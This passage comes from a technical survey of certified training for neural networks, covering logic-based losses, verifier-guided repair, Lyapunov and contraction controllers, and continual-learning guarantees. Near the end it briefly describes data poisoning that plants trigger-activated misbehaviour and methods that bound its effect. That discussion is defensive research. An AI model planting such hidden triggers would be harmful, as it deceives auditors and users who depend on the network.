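| if A, then B | loss of "not A, or B" |

A strict inequality such as b < a also adds a fixed penalty when a = b, which the example below omits.

Suppose "near" means a distance d of at most 2 (in thousands of feet) and "ahead" means an angle θ of at most 0.1 radians to either side. Let s₀ be the score for "clear of conflict" and s₁ to s₄ the scores for the four turns. The system follows the lowest score, so the rule is:

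if d ≤ 2 and |θ| ≤ 0.1, then s₁ < s₀ or s₂ < s₀ or s₃ < s₀ or s₄ < s₀.

The translation goes as follows:

- The "if" becomes an "or": the distance is above 2, or the angle is above 0.1, or one of the turns has a lower score than s₀.
- "d > 2" costs max(2 − d, 0), and "|θ| > 0.1" costs max(0.1 − |θ|, 0).
- Each "sᵢ < s₀" costs max(sᵢ − s₀, 0).
- The "or" multiplies all six costs together.

For an aircraft at d = 1 and θ = 0.05, with s₀ = 0.1 and turn scores s₁ to s₄ of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network wrongly advises "clear of conflict". The loss is only 1 × 0.05 × (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.00012, even though the violation is clear, because the "or" is computed as a product and most of the factors are small. The first two factors depend only on the input, so training cannot change them, and a designer who samples only from inside the region can drop them. The remaining product is most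 sensitive to s₁, the turn score closest to s₀, so gradient descent lowers s₁ fastest.

Fuzzy logics, unlike DL2, give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In one of them, Gödel logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of the two. DL2 represents truth as 0 and falsehood as any positive number, so no simple formula swaps them. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) traces DL2's lack of a general "not" to this range of values. Fuzzy logics have a fixed range, but someone has to decide where false ends and true begins. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a common language for stating these logics and comparing their properties.

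Translating the logic into code can also introduce errors. Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, examined an earlier system for teaching robots rules about movement over time, and found that its code treated "≠" differently from the paper describing it. They wrote their own loss in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated the training code from it. They proved that, as a smoothing parameter goes to zero, the loss tends to zero if and only if the movement obeys the rule.

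That theorem covers only one recorded movement, not the movements the network would produce from other starting points. DL2 has the same limit, because its loss can be zero at 10,000 sampled encounters even if the network violates the constraint in a narrow region between them.

### A small car that nobody could verify

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to train a network to follow a logical rule and then prove that it did. They drove a small camera car on a track of Lego road plates and took 385 pictures, each labelled with the centre of the path ahead. To make verification easier, they shrank the pictures to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels and used a network with only about 234,000 weights, which outputs the two coordinates of the centre. The rule was local, requiring that changing every pixel in a picture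 by up to ε not move either coordinate by more than δ.

Bukhari and colleagues trained one network on the pictures alone and another with the rule added, using Gödel logic. For the second, a gradient search looked for the worst change to each picture, and the logical loss penalised the violation found by the search. An automatic method balanced this loss against the prediction error. They measured success by constraint accuracy, the share of predictions for which the rule held. They plot it without stating figures, and describe the improvement from constrained training as drastic.

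Then they tried to verify both networks, and proved the rule for neither:

- α,β-CROWN would have needed modification, because the network predicts coordinates instead of a class.
- Reluplex and another tool rejected the network because it contained operations they did not support.
- One tool, nnenum, stopped with an error, and another, ERAN, ran but returned "unknown".
- NNV, a Matlab toolbox, did return bounds. With changes of 0.001 to the normalised picture, it placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the constrained one. With changes of 0.01, the bounds for both covered the whole picture.

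Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the networks are sensitive to small changes, but the bounds may just be loose. Penalising violations that a search finds does not tighten a verifier's bounds, and here the constrained network's bounds were slightly wider.

Part of the trouble was that the network used max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, and a smooth tanh output. Many tools at the time supported neither. Tools have since improved, and Ladner and colleagues list both operations among those that α,β-CROWN supported in 2026. Even a successful proof, though, would have covered only small balls around pictures already in the data. This limit is usual for photographs, and better software will not remove it.

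### Train, verify, add the counterexample, train again

When the region is a box of measurements, a verifier can take part in the training. The simplest loop has four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Ask the verifier for a counterexample anywhere in the region.
3. If there is one, add it to the training data with a penalty for breaking the rule, and go back to step 1.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, stop.

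*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes repairs on 34 ACAS Xu networks. All of them violated the rule that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The original training data were unavailable, so the experiments used random inputs labelled with the original network's scores to keep the rest of the advice from changing.

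If the loop stops at step 4, the rule is proven for the final weights. The function g(x) is positive where the rule holds and negative where it fails. The loop is guaranteed to stop if every round of training brings g up to at least δ at all the stored counterexamples and g never changes faster than L per unit of distance. Any new counterexample must then lie more than δ/L away from every old one, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points.

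The number of rounds can still be very large. With one input between −1 and 1, a slope limit of 1,000 (as steep as the earlier spike) and δ = 0.1, there is room for about 20,000 counterexamples, and the count grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee either assumption. It may fail to fix the violations at all the stored points at once, particularly if no network of that size can obey the rule and fit the data. If the slopes can grow, each repair may move the violation into a smaller gap between the points.

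### ART: split the region instead

A training loop can also collect boxes of inputs instead of single points. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) covers the region with boxes and computes, for each box, a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from it. The loss is the greatest distance from any output in that set to the outputs the rule allows. In each round, gradient descent changes the weights to reduce this loss along with the ordinary one, and the program splits boxes where the loss is still high.

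Their small driving example shows why the splitting matters. A network receives the relative speed v of an object and its angle θ, and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". For every v from 0 to 5 and every θ from 0.5 to 2.5 (an object ahead that is not moving away), "report" must score higher. The untrained network computes

report = ReLU(v + 0.5θ) − ReLU(v − θ),
ignore = 0.5 × ReLU(v + 0.5θ) + ReLU(v − θ).

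Interval arithmetic on the whole region puts "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625, so in the worst case "ignore" would lead by 11.875. Splitting each input's range in half gives four boxes, and the largest worst-case lead among them is 9.125. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. Nearly half of the original figure came from the loose interval bounds, and training on it would have corrected errors the network never makes. After 11 rounds and 76 boxes, the loss was zero in every box, which proves the rule for the whole region, except for exact ties.

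On ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used tighter bounds than intervals, and concluded that safety did not cost much accuracy. A paper on a rival method, *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), gives a less favourable account of the cost:

| ACAS Xu networks | Safe after ART | Mean accuracy after ART |
|---|---|---|
| 36 that broke a rule | 36 | 94.4% |
| 9 that were already safe | 9 | 94.3% |

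ART succeeded on all 45 networks, but according to the paper, accuracy fell by nearly six percentage points, even for the nine networks that had nothing to repair. The original weights of those nine already satisfied the safety rules, so safety can't explain the loss. It more likely comes from training for weights that ART's own bounds can confirm are safe.

ART stops with a proof when the loss reaches zero in every box. If the current weights obey the rule with some slack, enough splitting will prove it, because the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. If they obey it with no slack, splitting may never be enough, just as IBP could not prove f(x) ≤ 1 in the running example with any number of pieces. If they violate the rule, only changing the weights can fix that, and gradient descent may fail to find a change that works. Lin and colleagues call their networks "correct-by-construction", but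 the proof applies only to the final weights.

### What stability requires of a controller

The designer of a controller often needs to know what happens after hundreds of decisions, not just whether a single output obeys a rule. For example, they may want to know whether a drone tilted by a gust will return to a level hover. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to determine this by looking one step ahead.

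The idea is to find a function V of the state that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction, the state must approach the target. Write x⁺ for the state one step after x, B for a box of states, and ρ and κ for two positive constants. The condition is:

for every x in B with V(x) < ρ: V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and x⁺ is also in B.

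The states in B with V(x) < ρ form the region of attraction. A system that starts there stays there, and after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 50 steps.

Suppose a system has one variable and x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where u is the controller's action. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. With u = −0.5x, the next state is 0.7x, so V(x) = x² falls by 51% every step and the condition holds everywhere. If the motor can only deliver actions between −1 and 1, the best possible next state from x = 6 is 1.2 × 6 − 1 = 6.2, which is farther from zero. No controller can recover from there, and the region of attraction ends at x = 5. In practice, much of the difficulty is finding a controller and a V for which this region is large.

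The condition is a specification over a region, so a neural network verifier can check it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine the controller, the equations of motion and V into one function whose output the verifier can bound. The verifier then runs branch and bound on the box-shaped region, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The condition needs a small tolerance at the target state, because V is zero there before and after the step and so doesn't decrease.

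### CT-BaB: splitting the hard parts during training

Earlier methods trained the controller and V together on counterexamples and verified them at the end. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead train on the verifier's bounds. They call the method CT-BaB. It measures the violation at a state as

min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + the amount by which x⁺ lies outside B}.

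The minimum expresses the "if": the value is zero or less when x is outside the region of attraction or when the step behaves as required. Training goes as follows:

1. Cut B into a grid of boxes, between about 12,000 and 58,000 in the experiments.
2. Compute a CROWN upper bound on the violation in each box, and reduce the positive bounds by gradient descent. A second, much smaller term penalises violations that a search finds.
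3. After each pass through the boxes, cut every box that still has a positive bound in two. The program tries each variable and chooses the cut that leaves the lowest loss.
4. When training ends, run α,β-CROWN to complete the proof, starting from the boxes that training produced.

CT-BaB's loss also penalises a region of attraction that contains too few random samples from B. Without this penalty, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V large almost everywhere, so that hardly any state has V(x) < ρ. The loss needs no penalty to keep V positive away from the target, because the formula for V guarantees this.

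Shi and colleagues compare their results with those of the best earlier method, counterexample-guided training by Lujie Yang and others. They report the volume of each region of attraction, which the table divides by the volume of B. A dash means that no controller from Yang's method was available. For the pole on a cart, a controller from an older method by Junlin Wu and others had a region of attraction that filled about 0.2% of the box and took 2.2 minutes to verify.

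| System | State variables | Region, earlier | Region, CT-BaB | Verification, earlier | Verification, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% | 88% | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 51% | 58% | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 8.4% | – | 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | – | 0.9% | – | 16 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 0.06% | 1.0% | 1.1 h | 49 s |
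| Quadrotor with lidar only | 8 | 0.0007% | 0.11% | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

In the last system, the controller receives only distance readings, so the state also includes the errors in its estimate of position and speed. The verified region for this system is 164 times as large as before, compared with 16 times for the ordinary quadrotor. It still covers only about a thousandth of the box, partly because an ellipsoid can fill at most 1.6% of an eight-dimensional box.

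CT-BaB saves time in verification, but training often takes longer. In total, it took 1.5 hours for the ordinary quadrotor, compared with 1.2 for the earlier method, and 2.8 hours for the lidar version, compared with 9.

Training leaves part of the proof unfinished. On the lidar quadrotor, training ended with 20 million boxes, 94% of which had a good enough bound. α,β-CROWN then had to examine another 2.7 billion pieces to settle the rest. When α,β-CROWN started from the undivided box instead, it had not finished after 12 hours. The boxes are therefore a useful product of training, because they record where the proof is hard.

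The controllers have only eight neurons in each hidden layer, and no system has more than eight variables. Shi and colleagues say that verification can still fail after training, in which case they would train for longer, and that the method may not work for systems with too many variables. It also needs equations for the motion, which the POLICE-based robot controllers did not need. In a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team built with CT-BaB for the 2026 competition, a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations. Verifiers then don't have to handle sines and cosines, but a proof applies only to the approximation.

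### Controllers that pull trajectories together

A Lyapunov function brings a system to one fixed target. A drone that follows a moving path needs something more general: any two trajectories should approach each other, so that a drone that starts off the path converges to it. This property is called contraction. If d is a suitable measure of distance between states, it says that

d after t seconds ≤ e^(−ct) × d at the start, for some c > 0.

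Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train one network as the controller and another to define the distance used to measure contraction. Contraction holds on a region if the average of a certain state-dependent matrix and its transpose has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region. CROWN bounds each entry of the matrix above and below over the whole region.

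With ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries. Testing every combination of their upper and lower limits would mean checking 2^100 matrices, more than 10^30. A 1994 theorem reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel at every training step.

How the matrix is written also affects the bounds that interval arithmetic gives. In a one-variable example, two formulas for the same quantity differ only in the order of multiplication, but the usual formula gives [−5.75, 1.5] and the other gives [−5, 0]. Only the second interval proves that the quantity is never positive.

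The test case was a quadrotor with ten state variables. Training began on a region 1% as wide as the final one and enlarged it each time the loss reached zero. After 644 seconds on a desktop computer, the proof covered positions within 10 units of the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5, and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. CT-BaB needed hours for eight variables, but it also accounts for the motors' limits and proves that the system never leaves its region. Harapanahalli and colleagues do neither, and list both as future work. Their path-following guarantee holds only if a tube around the path lies entirely inside the verified region. In simulations, some trajectories left the region and the controller brought them back, but no proof covers flight outside the region.

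### Certificates for staying safe

A neural safety certificate establishes that a system stays inside a region. The certificate is a network that labels each state as safe or not, and it must meet two conditions across the entire state space. No state labelled safe may break the safety constraint, and every step from such a state must lead to another state labelled safe. Together these conditions imply that a system that starts in a state labelled safe remains safe at every later step. Unlike a Lyapunov function, the certificate doesn't require the system to settle, so it also suits a robot that has to keep moving.

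The cersyve benchmark in the 2026 verification competition consists of 12 such problems with two to six state variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, each network already contains the equations of motion, the constraint and the controller, so a general-purpose verifier can treat both tests as ordinary conditions on the network's outputs. Some of the certificates the developers supply have had only a first round of training, and others have also been fine-tuned. Their full software also offers adversarial training and verifier-guided training, which uses the same loop described earlier but trains a certificate instead of an advisory network.

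## Does a guarantee survive further training?

The proofs for the ACAS Xu networks and the small flight controllers, unlike a guarantee by construction, each apply to only one setting of the weights. They no longer apply once an engineer retrains the network to fit new data or add a task.

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, measured how often further training loses a proof. They started with 42 ACAS Xu networks that provably never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They retrained each one on encounters where "clear of conflict" is the right advice, and could then prove the rule for only 37. They also trained one classifier on five of the ten MNIST digits and another on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and proved robustness around 25 images for each. After teaching each network the other five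 classes, they could not prove robustness around any of the 50 images. Their verifier is incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true property, so some of the properties they could no longer prove may still have held.

One remedy is to store the limits on every neuron that make up each rule's proof. Retraining then includes a few random inputs from the rule's region, labelled by the old network, and penalises the new network for leaving the stored limits. Afterwards the program checks each rule again and adjusts the network's biases if a check fails. This preserved all 102 rules in the experiments, and only one network needed its biases adjusted. But the check comes after training and can fail, so the engineer doesn't know until then whether the update is usable.

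### Proving the rule for a set of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do the proof first, for a whole set of weights, and then keep later training inside that set. The running example with an adjustable weight shows the idea:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − w × ReLU(x).

At x = 1, the output is 2 − w. Suppose it must stay at or above 0.5. The current weight, w = 1, gives an output of 1, and the requirement holds for every w up to 1.5, so the program can enforce it during further training by capping w at 1.5, without a new proof. If training on new data would move w to 1.3, the program applies the update unchanged. If it would move w to 2, which would lower the output to 0, the program sets w to 1.5 instead.

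For the general definition, let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly the network with weights θ does on an example x with correct answer y. In the experiments, φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A set T of weight settings is a locally invariant domain (LID) if it is connected, contains the current weights, and satisfies

for every θ′ in T: the expected value of φ(θ′, x, y) is at most δ.

The expectation is over the data distribution of the original task, so δ = 0.1 means an accuracy of at least 90%. If the current network meets the requirement, the set containing only its current weights qualifies as an LID, but it allows no updates. The aim is therefore to find the largest possible LID.

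In practice T is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Projecting an update onto the box means clipping each weight to its limits. The guarantee doesn't cover how well the network will learn the new task. After several tasks, training has to stay inside the intersection of their boxes, which is also a box. Checking an update only requires comparing each weight with its two limits, and a cryptographic proof could show that the weights are within them without revealing the weights.

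### Interval bounds over weights

To certify a box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation with the roles reversed, so that the input is a fixed example and the weights are intervals. From the second layer on, the incoming values are intervals too. If a weight lies within r of w, and an incoming value lies within s of h, their product lies within

|w|s + r|h| + rs

of wh. Bounding the whole network this way costs at most four times as much as running it once.

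Suppose the second neuron in the running example also has an adjustable input weight a, so that it computes ReLU(ax). For positive a, the output at x = 1 is then 2 − wa. If w and a are both between 0.8 and 1.2, then by the formula their product is within 0.44 of 1. The output is then at least 0.56, so the rule holds for every such pair.

The rule holds whenever wa ≤ 1.5, so a box of positive weights is safe if its largest w times its largest a is at most 1.5. The upper limits for w and a could be 1.5 and 1, or 1.25 and 1.2, or 1 and 1.5. The largest box is not necessarily the most useful, because the next task may need weights outside it. If that task needs w = 1.4, the box must allow w to reach at least 1.4, which leaves little room for a.

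To bound accuracy from below, the program counts an example as correct only if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. This bound can be too low even for a network with a single weight w. Suppose the network classifies one example correctly when w is at least 1, and another when w is at most 2. If w can be anywhere between 0 and 3, at least one example is always classified correctly, so accuracy never falls below 50%. But each example is misclassified for some w in that range, so the bound is 0%.

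### Searching for the largest box

The search maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − upper bound on the average of φ).

The search alternates between moving the sides of the box along the gradient of this total and updating λ. It raises λ if the bound exceeds δ and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search replaces it with the average probability that the network gives the correct class, but the final certificate uses accuracy itself.

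In a test with two tasks, the boxes that worked best for the second task appeared early in the search, although the box was still growing after 1,000 steps. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the later growth is mostly in weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that matter for the next task stay almost fixed. They therefore stop the search early and save several boxes along the way. Later training can use whichever saved box is closest to the proposed weights or gives the lowest loss on the current batch.

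### From a sample to the true accuracy

The bound covers only the examples used to compute it, whereas the definition concerns the whole data distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, supplies a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires a bound of at least 93.9% on the sample. With 100 examples the margin is 12.2 points, and the sample would have to show an impossible 102.2%.

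The margin is valid only if the examples used to compute it influenced neither the weights nor the choice of box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, but their pseudocode computes the box from the same sample that trained the network. Getting the stated confidence requires certifying the finished box on fresh data. Choosing later among ten saved boxes also requires a larger margin, because any of the ten certificates could be wrong by chance.

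### The forerunner: InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced InterContiNet, a method that trains networks inside nested weight boxes. For each task, the method first trains the centre of the box in the ordinary way. It then makes the box as wide as the previous task's box allows, and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the current accuracy. In one experiment, the network reached 95.3% on the first task and the fraction was 95%, so no later training could reduce accuracy on that task below about 90.5%. That guarantee applies to the training examples, with no correction for a finite sample.

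In the experiments, the network learned ten classes in five pairs, one pair after another. In the easiest setting, the network is told which pair an image comes from. In the second, it chooses between the same two answers for every pair, such as odd or even. In the hardest, it must choose among all ten classes. The table shows the average accuracy over all five pairs after the network has trained on the last one. LwF trains the network to keep its old outputs on the new data, but gives no guarantee.

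| Images | Training | Pair known | Same two answers | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| MNIST | LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| MNIST | InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| MNIST | All data at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 64.7% | 69.2% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LwF | 93.0% | 77.0% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | InterContiNet | 72.6% | 69.5% | 19.1% |
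| CIFAR-10 | All data at once | 93.1% | 90.5% | 82.7% |

For CIFAR-10, Wołczyk and colleagues set the guaranteed fraction to only 10%, so with two classes the guarantee could be far worse than guessing. The step size for adjusting the widths ranged from 1,000 in one MNIST experiment to 10⁻²⁰ in one CIFAR-10 experiment. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this instability to loose interval bounds. InterContiNet also excludes batch normalisation, because later data would change the stored averages in ways that cannot be bounded in advance.

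### What the newer method achieved

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks. The number of weights that could change after the first task varied greatly:

| Experiment | First task | Later training | Weights that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | One pair of digits | Four more pairs | All weights of a small network with two convolutional layers and an output layer |
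| Split-CIFAR10 | One pair of classes | Four more pairs | Only the classifier on top of a ResNet18 image network |
| Hate speech | Comments from the Jigsaw dataset | Each of five other datasets | Only a linear layer on top of frozen text embeddings |
| Sentiment | English reviews | Texts in other languages | Only a linear layer on top of frozen text embeddings |

The paper plots most of the accuracies and certificates without listing the numbers. On Split-MNIST, every method did well when the network was given the pair each image came from. In the two harder settings, accuracy fell as tasks accumulated. The LID method remained competitive with LwF and EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, which left little freedom to learn.

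Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the LID method, including 13 to compute the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 for the box, and ordinary training took 16.

On Split-CIFAR10, the LID method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives at telling animals from other objects. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the measured accuracy of the methods without guarantees. This is usual for a worst-case bound, but a user who relies only on the certificate has to plan for a worse network than they probably have. Choosing among all ten classes remained very hard for every method.

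In the hate-speech experiments, the certificate covered macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful comments. The method often guaranteed that the network would keep a large part of its original accuracy, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new dataset. The sentiment results were similar. On some new datasets, the constrained networks matched or beat the EWC baseline. But the plots show results for several embedding models against a baseline built on only one of them, so a better embedding could explain some of the improvements over EWC.

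### An average is not a rule for every input

All these certificates concern average accuracy on a data distribution. A guarantee of 90% accuracy allows errors on 10% of inputs, and those could include every example of a rare but dangerous case. It also does not cover inputs that the distribution never produces.

Overall accuracy can also fall sharply while guarantees over input regions still hold. In another experiment, Pham and Sun trained a network on the MNIST digits two at a time. After five rounds, their method had preserved all 25 robustness proofs, which were for images of 0 and 1. But the network recognised none of the test images of the digits 2 to 7, and its overall accuracy was 34.2%.

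Guaranteeing that a rule stays true for every input in a region during later training requires intervals over inputs and weights together. In the running example, suppose the rule is f(x) ≥ −0.5 on [−1, 1]. The lowest outputs are at the ends, f(−1) = 0 and f(1) = 2 − w, so the rule holds for every w up to 2.5. But IBP's lower bound is −w, as before, so it proves the rule only for w up to 0.5. The current weight, w = 1, is above that limit, so IBP cannot certify any box around it.

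Dividing the region also helps here. On [−1, 0], the second neuron is off and w has no effect. On [0, 1], the lower limit is 1 − w, which proves the rule for w up to 1.5. Cutting [0, 1] into ten equal pieces proves it for w up to 2.4, close to the true limit. A method for rules over regions would therefore have to divide the input region while it searches for the weight box, and compute bounds for every piece at each step. It would not need a finite-sample correction, because the pieces cover the whole region.

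*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) already provides the basic calculation, which propagates intervals for the inputs, weights and biases together. The paper uses it to study how likely a network with randomly drawn weights is to satisfy a rule. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They verified rules for collision-avoidance networks with about 5,000 weights in under a second, and obtained useful certificates for traffic-sign networks with 471,000 weights. The weight intervals in this work cover values that are plausible given the training data, and were not designed to leave room for retraining.

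Checking that a network stays safe across a range of weights is probably harder in the worst case than ordinary verification, where the weights are fixed. A ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear, but when weights in successive layers can vary, they are multiplied together, which produces polynomials. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is safe for every weight setting in a box is ∀ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a set of polynomial conditions holds for all real values of the variables.

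### SafeAdapt: every dangerous state, not an average

A rule that must hold for every input is easier to handle when the inputs form a finite list. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses this to extend LIDs to reinforcement learning. The engineer supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The specification requires the policy to choose a safe action in every critical state of the original task.

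To make this suitable for gradient descent, SafeAdapt sums the probabilities the policy gives to the safe actions in each critical state, and takes the lowest sum over all critical states. If no critical state has more than M safe actions, a lowest sum above M/(1 + M) is enough.

If states have up to three safe actions, the total probability of the safe actions has to exceed 3/4. In a state with three, at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/4, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/4, so the most probable action is safe. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a single safe action with a probability of 25% would also be the most probable if four unsafe actions had 18.75% each.

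SafeAdapt then searches for the largest weight box, centred on the original policy, in which every policy meets this condition. It trains on the new task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and clips the weights to the box after every step. The guarantee holds only if the robot always takes the most probable action instead of choosing at random.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, which move between the first task and the second. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the apples move too. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

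| World | Training on the new task | Critical states safe, old task | Episodes safe, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | None | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Ordinary | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | None | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
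| Poisoned Apple | Ordinary | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The share of critical states in which a policy is safe can be a misleading measure of how often its episodes are safe. In Frozen Lake, the policy was still safe in 88% of the old task's critical states after ordinary training, but only 10% of its episodes were safe, presumably because the unsafe states lay on its usual path. In Poisoned Apple, the policy was unsafe only in states it didn't visit, so every episode was safe.

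SafeAdapt also kept the old task fully safe on larger Frozen Lake grids, with a modest loss of reward on the new task at 8 × 8. The guarantee covers only the old task's hazards, so it would not stop the agent from falling into a new hole. The box may also contain no policy that reaches the goal. The guarantee requires a complete list of critical states, which rules out robots with continuous positions and speeds unless somebody divides those into a finite grid.

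### Why the early layers barely move

The main weakness of these methods is that interval bounds loosen with depth. A change in an early weight passes through every later layer, and each can loosen the bound further. Last-layer weights avoid this, so their intervals can be much wider for the same effect on the bound.

In a deep network, the search therefore gives the early layers very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can become effectively frozen, and that useful guarantees for large models require careful design. They offer several ways to work within this limit:

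- **Train only the last layers.** A frozen body adds no looseness, so the size of the underlying model doesn't matter. Three of their four experiments work this way, but the network can then learn only what a new classifier can extract from the old features.
- **Choose which weights to free.** In one Split-MNIST test, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary LID. When they used some data from the second task to decide which weights to free, and froze the other 82.5%, it rose to 73%. Without data from the second task, the best result was 39%. The results varied widely between runs.
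- **Compute a new box.** If the developer has kept examples from earlier tasks, the search can start again from the current weights. On Split-MNIST with all ten classes, a store of 15,000 examples gave better results than A-GEM, a method without guarantees that also stores examples. But each new box used only 200 examples per task, for which the Hoeffding margin is 8.7 points at 95% confidence.
- **Make the first network less confident.** A network trained on two classes tends to assign every image to one of them with near certainty, so learning a third class requires large changes. A penalty on confident answers to random inputs shortens the distance.

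None of these tightens the bounds. Anisimov and colleagues note that CROWN or a similar method could replace IBP, though it would require more computation. They leave larger environments and longer sequences of tasks to future work.

Another option is to keep the old weights and check each new prediction. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this for networks that process graphs. A learned module proposes changes to the network's internal values while it runs, and a checker bounds their effect on the output. The system returns the new prediction only if every class provably keeps at least a fixed share of the probability that the old network gave it. Otherwise it returns the old prediction. With a share of 90%, a class that had a probability of 80% could not fall below 72%.

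This check protects individual predictions instead of an average, but it makes every run slower. In a test on a graph of research papers, each call took 1.42 times as long as the old network alone, and the average loss improved by only 0.0065. The check doesn't use the correct labels, so it protects the old network's mistakes as much as its correct answers.

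## How can an outsider check that the training run obeyed its constraints?

An auditor who has the weights and a specification that a verifier can prove or disprove does not need to know how the developer trained the network. A proof about the finished network holds whether or not the developer was honest.

Evidence about training matters when the developer keeps the weights secret, or when the property is too hard to check after training. For example, someone may alter the training data so that the network misbehaves only when a particular pattern appears in the input, and an auditor who doesn't know the pattern can't tell which region to check. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant some kinds of behaviour that no feasible inspection of the finished model will find.

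Evidence about a training run can support three claims: that the developer followed the stated procedure, that the weights lie in a stated set, or that the network's behaviour meets the specification. An auditor usually wants the third, but most existing methods prove one of the first two.

### Bounding every run that altered data could produce

Altering training data to change a network's behaviour is known as data poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced a way to bound its effect, which Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended to the removal and replacement of examples. The method computes a set Θ of weight settings such that

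for every dataset D′ that the stated changes allow, training on D′ gives weights in Θ.

Bounding the network's outputs over all of Θ then covers every network that the altered data could have produced.

A model with one weight, f(x) = wx, shows how a gradient step works with intervals. Suppose all four training examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and an attacker may change one label by up to 0.4. With squared error, each example's gradient is 2(w − y). Training starts at w = 0 and subtracts 0.25 times the average gradient at each step.

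1. At w = 0, every unaltered gradient is −2. The attacker can move one of them by 0.8, which moves the average by 0.2, so the average lies between −2.2 and −1.8. The new weight is between 0.45 and 0.55.
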